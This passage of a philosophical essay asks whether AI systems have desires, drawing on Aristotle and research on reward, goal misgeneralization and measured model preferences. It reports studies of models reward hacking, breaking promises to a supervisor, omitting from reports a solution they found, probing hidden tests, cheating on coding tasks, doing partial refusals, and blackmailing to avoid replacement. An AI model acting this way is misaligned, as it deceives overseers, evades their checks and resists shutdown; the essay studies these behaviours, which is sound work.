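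Ramos-Umaña shows that the disagreement starts to narrow for ends below happiness. He points out that Aristotle speaks of deciding on a whole way of life, such as politics or philosophy. Someone who wants to be happy may decide on a healthy life, then on a balanced diet, then on this salad. Each conclusion becomes the end that the next deliberation aims at. Cammack can accept all of this, because everything in the series is still for the sake of happiness, which remains the only end that no one decides on.

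### What starts deliberation

If people deliberate on purpose, it may seem that they must first decide to deliberate. Aristotle considers this in the *Eudemian Ethics* (Book 8, chapter 2, 1248a16–29), while discussing people who succeed without reasoning well because they happen to want the right thing at the right time. He asks whether luck is responsible for their wanting it.

Aristotle argues that deliberation must start from something other than deliberation. If every deliberation had to start from an earlier one, the series would never end, and nobody has gone through an endless series. He says the same of thinking in general. If luck were the only other possible starting point, everything people think and do would come from luck. Aristotle instead says that the starting point is something greater than reason, a god or the divine element in us. Commentators disagree about whether he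 means a god outside the person or the person's own intellect.

Price draws a more modest conclusion from the passage. Deliberating is fully rational and intentional, but it does not result from an earlier deliberation. A wish for something that seems achievable is enough to start it. For example, a man sees that a stranger is lost, wants to help, and starts thinking about how.

Cammack cites the same lines as evidence that deliberation has to stop at ends we do not deliberate about. But the regress in the *Eudemian Ethics* concerns how deliberation begins. It rules out deliberating about *every* end before acting on it, which still allows an earlier deliberation about becoming a doctor, provided that the series of deliberations began with something other than deliberation.

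It can't count against a machine that something outside its reasoning started that reasoning, because the same is true of everyone who deliberates. The difference lies in what starts it. In Aristotle's account of human deliberation, this includes a wish that belongs to the person.

### The General Problem Solver

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, which worked on logic proofs and puzzles. A user gave it a starting situation, a goal, a set of operations, and a table showing which operations reduced which kinds of difference. The program compared the situation with the goal, found a difference, and looked up an operation that would reduce it. If it could not yet apply that operation, it set a new goal of reaching a situation where it could, and repeated the process.

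Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and his car can change that. But the car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries. He needs the shop to fit one, so he has to tell them, which he can do by telephone.

This is very close to the doctor's reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig quote Aristotle's account of deliberation and describe the General Problem Solver, built some 2,300 years later, as an implementation of his algorithm. They add that this kind of analysis is not enough to decide what to do when several actions would reach the goal, or when none would reach it completely. Aristotle raises the case of several actions but gives no method for choosing between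 them.

The comparison has limits, because Aristotle denies that mathematical searches are deliberation, even though the geometer also works backwards from a figure to a line. So searching backwards is not enough to make something deliberation. Much of the General Problem Solver's work was on proofs, which made it closer to the geometer than to the doctor.

In the program, the end is a parameter, a value that the user supplies and the program does not change. It plays one role of a desire, determining which operation the program picks, but not the other two that Aristotle's arguments require. When the search succeeds, the program prints a solution, and someone else has to act on it. Nor does anything in the program take the end as good, since the program would follow the same steps to search for a way to make a patient ill.

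The human skill that most resembles the program's is what Aristotle calls cleverness (*deinotes*), the ability to find and carry out the means to any goal, good or bad (1144a23–26). The program has something like a clever crook's skill at finding means, but it lacks the crook's desire for the money.

The General Problem Solver also has no way to reconsider its goal. It stops when it reaches the goal or runs out of things to try. The woman who finds that the flight costs a month's wages may drop the visit, because she wants other things too. A programmer could add limits and have the program abandon any goal that exceeded them, but the limits would be further parameters. Adding more search, or more numbers for the search to use, does not supply a desire, though this doesn't prove that no program could have one.

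A person can come to want an end that someone else has given her. A hospital can assign a doctor a patient she has never heard of, and she can then want him to recover. The program's end also comes from outside, but the program has not taken it up as the doctor has.

### Reasoning in words

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers now train many of them to do so at length. The text becomes part of the model's input, so an early step can affect a later one. For example, writing "I should run the tests first" makes an agent more likely to output a command to run them next.

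In two respects this is closer to human deliberation than the General Problem Solver was. When a user asks for something vague, such as a clearer version of a report, the model may work out what would make the report clear to these readers before it changes anything. Wiggins considers this the main task of deliberation. The model can also write that its plan has a drawback the user would not accept, and propose a different aim.

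A model can write the same steps of deliberation for very different purposes. It can write them as the thoughts of a doctor in a novel who is desperate to save a patient, as a student's answer to an examination question, or, when it runs as an agent, as the reasoning that leads to a real command. The words may be identical in all three cases, including "I want him to recover", so the words alone cannot show whether they come from a wish.

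There is also evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked answers, arranged so that the right option was always (A). On new questions, the models then picked (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for (A) and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are old now, and the experiment doesn't rule out that written reasoning sometimes guides the answer, but it shows that the reasoning a model writes may not be the reasoning that led to the act.

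Even if the written steps do guide what an agent does, on Bobzien's reading they would still leave out half of a decision, because the judgment at the end of the steps has to help cause a desire. On Charles's reading, someone could argue that nothing more is needed. If judging that one should run the tests, in the way that leads straight to running them, is the same thing as desiring to run them, then an agent that made this judgment would have the desire. The argument would then depend on whether the agent judges anything or only produces the sentence that a person who judged would write.

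Written reasoning does change where to look for a desire. With the General Problem Solver, the user wrote the goal, and the program plainly added no end of its own. A language model also settles choices that its instructions leave open, such as whether to stop before a step that would delete someone's files. Its inclinations in these choices come largely from its training.

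## Whether a training objective or a reward signal is a desire

Prediction error and reward are numbers that a training program uses to change a network, but the network need not aim to reduce the error or increase the reward. Engineers often say that a language model "tries" to predict the next word, or that a system in reinforcement learning "wants" reward. AI systems would have desires if these descriptions were literally true, but they may not be, since they could describe only how the network was trained.

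### The prediction objective

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers call the prediction error the *loss*. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next. Suppose the text reads "the doctor told her to rest". If the network gave "rest" a probability of 20%, the loss is about 1.61. After a small adjustment to its parameters, the network may give "rest" 21%, which lowers the loss to about 1.56.

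A desire leads an agent to choose one option over another, but during pretraining the network has no options that matter, because the text already exists and the network's outputs can't change the next word. Its outputs affect what comes next only when it later generates text, and by then the program has usually stopped computing a loss. If the network wanted above all to make the next word easy to predict, it would repeat one word forever. Language models do sometimes get stuck in loops like this, but they mostly produce varied text, which is harder to predict.

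The people running the training do want the loss to fall. Their desire explains why the training happens, much as a user's desire explains why the General Problem Solver had its goal.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers a better candidate, because here the system's outputs affect its score. Many developers use policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that earned a high reward. In its simplest form, the rule is:

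new θ = old θ + (step size × reward × slope)

Here θ (theta) is a parameter of the system, and the slope is how fast the logarithm of the chosen output's probability rises as θ rises.

Suppose a system has a single parameter, θ, and two options, A and B. It chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ), a formula that turns any number into a probability. The grader gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and the step size is 1.

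1. At the start θ is 0, so A and B each have a probability of 50%.
2. The system happens to pick A, and the grader returns 1.
3. The slope for A is 1 minus the current probability of A, which is 0.5.
4. The new θ is 0 + (1 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.
5. The probability of A is now 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%.

If the system picks A again, the same rule raises the probability to about 71%. If it had picked B on the first try, the reward of 0 would have left θ unchanged.

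After the first step, the system keeps only the number 0.5. It could have reached the same state by picking B and receiving −1, since the slope for B is −0.5 and the two minus signs cancel. Someone who examined the system afterwards could not tell whether the grader had rewarded A or penalized B. So what makes the system favour A now is not a representation of the reward.

In real training, the network has billions of parameters, and the program often compares each score with the average of several attempts. A large network can also represent things that this toy system cannot, including facts about its own training. But the reward still enters as a multiplier in the update, and the network need not represent the reward when it later acts.

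A reward of 1 changes a network through the update rule, without appealing to any appetite in the network. The word "reward" makes this easy to miss, because someone who teaches a dog to sit by giving it biscuits relies on an appetite for biscuits that the dog already had.

### Reward as cause and reward as aim

The reward caused the toy system's disposition to pick A, but it does not follow that the system picks A *in order to* get the reward. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx says reward is puzzling because it has to supply signals simple enough to update a learner and also be something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. One thing might do both, but we cannot assume that it does.

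Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against the common expectation that very capable systems would end up pursuing their own reward signal, for example by seizing the button that delivers it. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the trash going in, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button changes it. It could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to press the button again. But nothing in its training has made that result attractive, because thoughts about the button did not lead to the trainer's earlier presses.

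Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If a system is rewarded only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not generally make having descendants their main aim.

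This reply shows that "the system wants reward" does not follow from "training selects for reward". Some systems might still want reward, as Turner grants. He proposes a useful test of whether a system does: see if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

Even if a system passed the test, that would not show that a reward signal is a desire. A man's thirst is distinct from the water he wants. In Aristotle's terms, the reward signal could at most be the good that arouses a desire. The desire would have to be some other state inside the system that moves it to pursue the signal.

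### Networks that learned to pursue something else

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks to play video games, then separated the reward from what had accompanied it during training. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the character generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

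Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the network to collect them anywhere.

In a second game, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The target in training was always both yellow and a diagonal line, so the reward could not determine whether the network would follow the colour or the shape.

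A third network earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, which made keys worth collecting. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the network made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it had already collected.

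In all three games the designers rewarded what they meant to reward, and the network still learned to pursue something else. This does not settle whether its disposition is a desire. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed when the pursuit of some goal explains it better than a fixed routine does. Aristotle would require more for desire, since he says in the *Physics* that plants send their roots down for the sake of nourishment, yet he denies that plants have desires.

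The training method used for CoinRun has two components: an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so helps to train the actor. In a further experiment, the critic's estimates were much higher near the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic is the part of this system most likely to have treated anything as good, and if it did, that thing was the wall rather than the coin.

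The researchers then made the wall permeable. The actor ran through it and kept going right every time it got there (114 times), leaving behind the spot that the critic rated most highly. So the component that assigned value and the component that moved the character had learned different things. In Aristotle's account, one state has to do both jobs. (An estimate of future points is also a long way from taking something to be good, so this reading is already generous to the critic.)

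### Do language models pursue the score?

Unlike a network that plays CoinRun, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner had argued that a system would develop other aims before it learned what reward was. He withdraws this argument in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, because a language model can represent reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training could then strengthen reasoning about it.

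He still denies that these models literally try to maximize their reward signals. He argues that people instead observe models sometimes finding unintended ways to appear to meet a specification. For example, a model asked to write a program might hard-code the answers that the tests check for. The model could be using a narrow trick that worked during training, without aiming to score well.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether something more general lies behind such tricks by changing what a model represented about its grader and observing whether and how its behaviour changed. The group, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used snapshots taken during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, without any safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented articles, memos and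 papers, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed. With a late snapshot, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A task about falsifying regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

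They also tested stylistic habits, such as whether a model uses single or double quotation marks in its code. During training, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, the preference shifted much less.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* describes a user who asks for an odd number while stray data reveals a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers "4". A single transcript like this could be a fluke, and the written reasoning may not have produced the answer. Comparing two copies of the model that represent the grader differently gives stronger evidence, because it shows that changing this representation changes what the model does.

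Since the preferences were invented, the original training can't have rewarded them, so behaviors learned in that training would not explain the results. The late snapshot seems to have a general disposition to do whatever the grader rewards. But this conclusion rests on one training run, mostly with short tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the model in other ways too.

Researchers have also looked for representations of the grader inside models. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suppressed one in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a related case in which Mythos 5 found a finished solution in a project's history, used it, and did not mention this in its report. A tool that translates internal activity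 into words produced a description of reasoning that had to look like good engineering and not just like "matching the grader". Anthropic warns that this tool can produce false descriptions.

In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, the same kind of intervention had mixed results. Pushing a model's internal activity away from the idea of automated grading made the model more willing to give a better answer that would score lower. Pushing it towards that idea made the model think more about cheating but not cheat more. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

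In some models, a representation of what the grader rewards determines which option the model chooses and, where the model has tools, leads to action. That covers two of the three roles of a desire. It is much less clear that the model pursues the score as something good. An office worker may tidy her desk before every inspection because she likes approval, because she fears losing her job, or out of habit. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish pursuing approval for its own sake from pursuing it for some further end, such as avoiding modification. A general habit of complying with anything that looks like a grading rule could also produce their results.

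Experiments could help show whether a model pursues a high score as an end, as a means or out of habit. If the model kept pursuing the score after learning that nobody would use it, the score would probably not be a means to something else. Telling an end from a habit would be harder. Experimenters would have to test whether the model finds new ways to get a high score when the familiar ones no longer work, and whether it ever gives up something else to get one.

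### The reward theory of desire

Some philosophers define desire in terms of reward, which the argument so far has treated as something outside desire. Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), argue that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, in the sense used in learning theory. A creature treats something as a reward when representing it as having come about tends to produce a signal that drives unconscious learning. In humans, they identify this signal with the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain.

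A mother who wants her son to pass an exam hears that he has passed. Her brain registers the news, which produces a reward signal, and her learning system adjusts. She may also feel pleased, and she may have helped him revise, but on this theory pleasure and motivation are normal effects of the desire rather than the desire itself. This is how the theory explains why someone can want sunshine for a friend's wedding without being able to affect the weather.

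Patrick Butlin defends a related view in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024). He argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may act for reasons. Together, the two views suggest that reinforcement learning may be the most direct way to build something that wants things.

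The reward theory is difficult to apply to language models. The mother's reward signal arises because *she* represents her son as having passed. When developers train a model to write code, a separate program runs the tests and returns the score, whether or not the model represents the tests as passed. Some developers do use a copy of the model to judge its answers, which is closer to the mother's case because the same parameters produce both the answer and the judgment used to train the model.

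The reward signal also stops when training ends. If desiring something means having a representation of it that tends to drive learning, a model with fixed parameters no longer has such desires, however purposefully it behaves. The model may still do some learning of its own within a single conversation, but that would need separate evidence, because the reward from the original training would not establish it. So the theory that gives reward the largest role in desire better supports attributing desire to the whole training set-up than to the model that people use.

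Aristotle's requirement that desire be directed at something as good raises a different problem, which the reward theory can partly answer. For a dog, food has only to appear as something to go after, and a defender could say that this appearance consists in treating food as a reward. But a learning rule and a number don't produce the appearance by themselves. Nothing in the toy system represents A, so A cannot appear to it at all. Schroeder and Arpaly would agree, because they require a representation too.

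For Aristotle, a thing appears good and this arouses the desire. On the reward theory of desire, a signal that the creature may know nothing about makes something an object of desire, whether or not the creature sees anything good in it. Even if the theory did apply to a machine, it would take a further argument to show that the machine has wish, because a system could treat high scores as a reward without judging them worth having. Its desire would then be closer to appetite, which Aristotle attributes to animals that never decide anything.

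### Training and habituation

Aristotle's account of how people acquire good desires looks at first like reinforcement learning. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, as builders learn to build by building. Practice can also have bad results, since people become bad builders by building badly. He describes punishment as a kind of medicine. Repeated practice produces a stable state of character (*hexis*).

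In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) propose that machines could acquire virtues from experience. They quote Aristotle's remark that virtues arise neither by nature nor against it, because nature makes us able to receive them and habit completes them. They suggest building a system that can form dispositions, then placing it where it can learn the right ones from people's reactions, reflection on its own past actions, and good examples.

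Training a network resembles habituation in several respects. Both use repetition to form a disposition that the learner doesn't yet have, and that disposition can outlast the rewards that produced it. Aristotle says that nobody could habituate a stone to rise, even by throwing it upward ten thousand times. A network differs from the stone because training changes how it behaves afterward. So an outside cause doesn't disqualify a disposition from being a desire. Whether the learner is responsible for an end it acquired this way is a separate question.

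The likeness does not extend to pleasure. Aristotle says in Book 2, chapter 3 that the pleasure or pain that comes with people's actions is a sign of their dispositions. Someone who turns down a third drink is temperate if they enjoy doing so, but not if they resent it. Habituation therefore has to change what the learner enjoys as well as what they do.

Berberich and Diepold set aside whether their machine would have true morality. For practical purposes, they would call it moral if its behaviour could pass for a human's. This is a reasonable aim for an engineer, but it leaves out the difference between Aristotle's two drinkers.

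Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), imagines a child who doesn't care for chess but plays because an adult gives him candy for playing, and more if he wins. While he plays only for candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. The adult hopes that in time he will find something in chess itself that he enjoys, such as working out a hard position, and cheating would then deprive him of that enjoyment. The candy can bring about this new desire without being its object.

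The late snapshot of o3 behaves rather like the child who still plays for candy, because it keeps its promise when the grader seems to reward honesty. A model that kept its promises whatever the grader rewarded would behave more like the child who has come to love the game. But this behavior wouldn't show that the model loved anything, since an ordinary chess computer doesn't cheat for candy either, and it enjoys nothing. The child also had an appetite for candy before the lessons began, which the adult could use to motivate the child, whereas a network starts reinforcement learning without any known appetite for its score.

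To extend the comparison, one would need to find something in the trained model that makes the act itself attractive, as enjoyment does for the child. A ranking of the model's choices when researchers offer it pairs of outcomes would be a start, if the ranking also affected what the model did outside those tests.

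## Preferences measured in language models, and whether they move the model to act

Researchers measure a language model's preferences by offering it two outcomes at a time and recording which one it picks. After enough picks, they can rank all the outcomes. The ranking shows what the model chooses when asked, and several experiments in 2026 tested whether these preferences affect anything else the model does.

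### From paired choices to a ranking

The method comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who fitted models' choices with a formula based on the work of Louis Thurstone, a psychologist who studied human judgments in the 1920s. In a Thurstonian model, each outcome has an average value, μ, but its value varies from one comparison to the next. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much it varies. The probability of picking outcome i over outcome j is

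P(i over j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50%. Suppose i has a mean of 1, j has a mean of 0, and both have a variance (σ²) of 1.

1. The means differ by 1.
2. The square root of 1 + 1 is about 1.41.
3. Dividing 1 by 1.41 gives about 0.71.
4. Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should pick i about 76% of the time.

If both variances were 4, the same difference in means would give only about 64%, because the values would be noisier. A program searches for the means and variances that best fit the recorded choices, and researchers test the fit on choices they left out.

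Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more coherent choices. Some models also valued people of certain nationalities above others, which their developers had presumably not intended. A ranking like this could be dangerous if it guided a model's actions.

Researchers can also rank tasks this way. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, one model strongly preferred maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests. When the researchers repeated the measurement three times, the new values correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. They also trained a simple function, called a probe, to predict these values from the network's internal activity.

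The formula depends only on differences between means, so adding 10 to every mean would leave all the probabilities unchanged. No particular mean therefore marks the point where an outcome becomes worth pursuing. Someone who has to choose between two dull films may pick the same one every time without wanting to see either.

### How stable the preferences are

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices about money. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a staff working paper from the US Federal Reserve, applies the same approach to ten open-weight models. In its version of the dictator game, the model offers another player a share of a pot of money. If the other player rejects the offer, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish player would offer nothing.

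Most of the models offered close to half the pot, whatever its size. Cook and colleagues estimate that these models dislike unequal outcomes more than people typically do in similar experiments. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick were the exceptions and usually offered little or nothing.

The offers depended on how the prompt described the game. When Mistral Small 3.1 advised the player holding the money, it recommended offering about 1% of the pot. When told to play that role itself, it offered about 44%. Offers generally moved toward zero when the prompt presented the same problem as a currency trade.

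The researchers could also steer a model's offers by changing its internal activity. They recorded how this activity differed between a prompt that called the model "rationally optimizing" and one that called it "fair and equitable", then added the difference during the game. With strong enough steering toward fairness, even Gemma 3 made more equal offers. Telling a model to answer as a particular fictional person had much less effect, except on Gemma 3.

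In a second task, the models searched for a job and had to accept or refuse each wage offered. Their choices were less consistent than in the first task, and nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below the unemployment benefit they were already getting.

These results don't show that the models have no stable preferences. A person may split a windfall with a stranger and then bargain hard over a currency trade, because the two situations call for different things. It also doesn't matter much that researchers can steer the preferences from inside the model, since an appetite changed by a drug is still an appetite. The job search result is harder to reconcile with stable preferences, because someone who wants as much income as possible has no reason to take a wage below the benefit.

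Cook and colleagues say that language models "don't actually want anything" because they are not sentient. The researchers don't argue for this claim, and their measurements would be the same if it were false.

### Do models work harder for what they rank highly?

If a preference moves a model to act, it should affect how well the model works for the outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

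First the researchers ranked outcomes for each model in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three areas, an outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 1,000 people of a given religion or 60 giant pandas. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. All seven models ranked saving 60 humans at the top of the animal list and saving cockroaches near the bottom.

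The researchers then told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. The four tasks were writing persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translating from Chinese. Three other models judged each pair without seeing the outcomes and could declare a tie.

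More than half of the 8,400 judged pairs were ties. In the rest, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. The table gives the percentage of wins for the first prompt in each comparison, with 95% confidence intervals for the overall figures.

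| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to make a special effort, or not | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 (71.8–81.8) |
| Called "world-class", or "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 (57.1–65.7) |
| High-ranked outcome, or low-ranked | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 (48.7–53.6) |
| Harmful outcome, or none mentioned | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 (35.7–45.3) |

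The instruction to make an effort also lengthened the essays by about 17 words on average, while a high-ranked outcome added less than one word. This comparison doesn't depend on the judges' taste.

The interval for preferred outcomes allows a small effect, since the true figure could be 53%. But calling a model "world-class" improved its writing far more than offering it an outcome from the top of its own ranking. The advantage of offering the preferred outcome also didn't grow steadily as the two outcomes moved further apart in the ranking.

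### Objections to the experiment

Zhou and Ackerman argue that the models still had room to write better, even though developers train them hard to produce good work, because telling them to make an effort improved the same kinds of work. Entries written with that instruction easily beat entries written from the ordinary prompt, but entries written for high-ranked outcomes beat ordinary-prompt entries only 48.6% of the time.

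This is a good reply for the writing tasks, but it doesn't extend to the coding problems the researchers used as an additional check. The models solved 57.7% of these problems with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none. However, urging the models to try harder had not improved their coding either.

Alternatively, the later stages of training may have broken an earlier link between preferences and quality. The experiment can't exclude this, because all seven models had been through those stages. But even if that happened, the ranking doesn't move the finished models in these tasks.

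It is also implausible that a sponsor would save a thousand lives because someone wrote the best essay, and a model that represented the offer as fake would have no reason to work harder for it. Ackerman answers that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' work, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion when they reasoned in writing before answering.

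Neither answer is conclusive. The harmful outcomes included research into bioweapons, and developers train models to react to such topics wherever they come up. A model could therefore write a worse essay after reading about bioweapons without representing the funding as real. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer, as it did in the experiment by Turpin and colleagues.

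The harmful outcomes also raise the possibility that models avoid bad outcomes without pursuing good ones. Where the two outcomes were furthest apart in the ranking, the preferred one won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman traces this to political policies, because the models wrote worse than usual for policies they ranked low but no better than usual for policies they ranked high. Aristotle treats avoidance and pursuit equally as signs of desire. Still, the simpler explanation is that poor work on a harmful or unpopular cause is a partial refusal, which the models had learned in training.

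### Models that report being motivated

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models gave consistent answers when asked again. They tended to rate coding tasks high and repetitive tasks, such as counting from one to a billion, low.

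The ratings also correlated with behaviour. When another model graded the work, its overall scores correlated with reported motivation at 0.33 to 0.41, similar to what psychologists find in people. In separate sessions, the researchers offered the model two tasks and told it to choose one and do it. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task's motivation rating was on average about 12 points higher than the rejected one's.

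Both groups can be right, because Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the consequences of doing it well. A pupil who says he prefers maths to French may also get better marks in maths, but perhaps only because he is better at it. To find out whether wanting something makes him work harder, a teacher could offer different prizes for the same maths test.

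The models' ratings depended partly on ability. They rose with a score that combined how well the model said it had mastered a task with how little it feared the task. A model may rate a coding task highly, and do it well, because its training included a lot of code.

Nahum and colleagues' experiment on choosing tasks doesn't conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's findings either, since they also found that models choose consistently. Nahum and colleagues stopped the output as soon as the model had chosen, so their experiment shows which task the model picked but not whether the model would have worked harder on it.

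Nahum and colleagues also added motivating or discouraging sentences before the tasks. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference, so there was no point in trying hard, reliably lowered the quality of its work. This is close to an instruction not to try, so the result fits the large effect of telling models to make an effort. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the motivation the models reported but had mixed effects on their work. Threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain in all but one model.

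Some of the ratings look more like knowledge of what motivates people than like reports about the models themselves. The researchers asked human participants how motivated a typical person would be to do 60 of the tasks, and the answers correlated with the models' ratings at 0.47. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, although they can't physically do the work. The participants expected this motivation of people but not of language models.

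### Advice, refusals and performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied several kinds of behaviour in the same five frontier models. They had the models rank 72 possible donation recipients, then used those recipients in other tasks without telling the models to act on their preferences.

All five models recommended giving money to the recipients they ranked highly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is not very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the choice as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to answer from their own rankings.

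The models also refused more often to advise on donations when they ranked the recipients low. Refusing is closer to avoidance than a low rating is, since the user goes without the advice. But refusals followed the rankings less consistently when the researchers instead asked reading questions and said that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. One model again refused more for recipients it ranked low, but another refused more for those it ranked high.

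On the reading questions, two models answered slightly more accurately for preferred recipients, one did the opposite, and two showed no clear pattern. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks, where the models worked as agents with tools, the researchers found no effect, though they tested too few cases to detect a small one.

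Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences, which could then reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. Or the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text, strong enough to settle a choice between two names but too weak to affect anything else. They think learned associations are the more likely source of their results.

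A ranking may also fail to predict other choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those estimates to predict their choices in the final round of several games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money they won for themselves. So the weak results for effort can't all be due to models having only one level of effort to give.

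### Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A state inside a model may affect its behaviour even if its stated preferences don't. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt various emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model did other tasks.

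Strengthening the patterns for particular emotions changed both what the model preferred and how it behaved. The pattern for a positive emotion, such as bliss, made the model more inclined to choose an activity, while the pattern for hostility made it less inclined. In a test where an early version of the model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, strengthening the pattern for desperation made blackmail more common, and strengthening the pattern for calm made it rarer. The desperation pattern also led to more cheating on programming tasks that had no honest solution.

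Anthropic's researchers call these *functional* emotions. We identify a functional state by its causes and effects, without claiming that anyone feels it. This leaves open whether such a state could be a desire in something with no body.

These experiments are better evidence of causation than the correlations between preferences and behaviour, because the researchers changed the patterns and observed the result. But a pattern's effects when artificially strengthened may differ from its effects in ordinary use. The same patterns also appear when the model writes about somebody else's emotions, so a pattern for desperation need not represent the model as desperate.

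Aristotle thinks an emotion can include a desire, and in the *Rhetoric* he defines anger as a desire, accompanied by pain, for revenge for a slight. The pattern for desperation has no particular object like revenge, since it promotes blackmail in one setting and cheating in another. It seems to work more like panic in someone leaving a burning building. The panic makes her push past people, but she heads for the door because she wants to get out.

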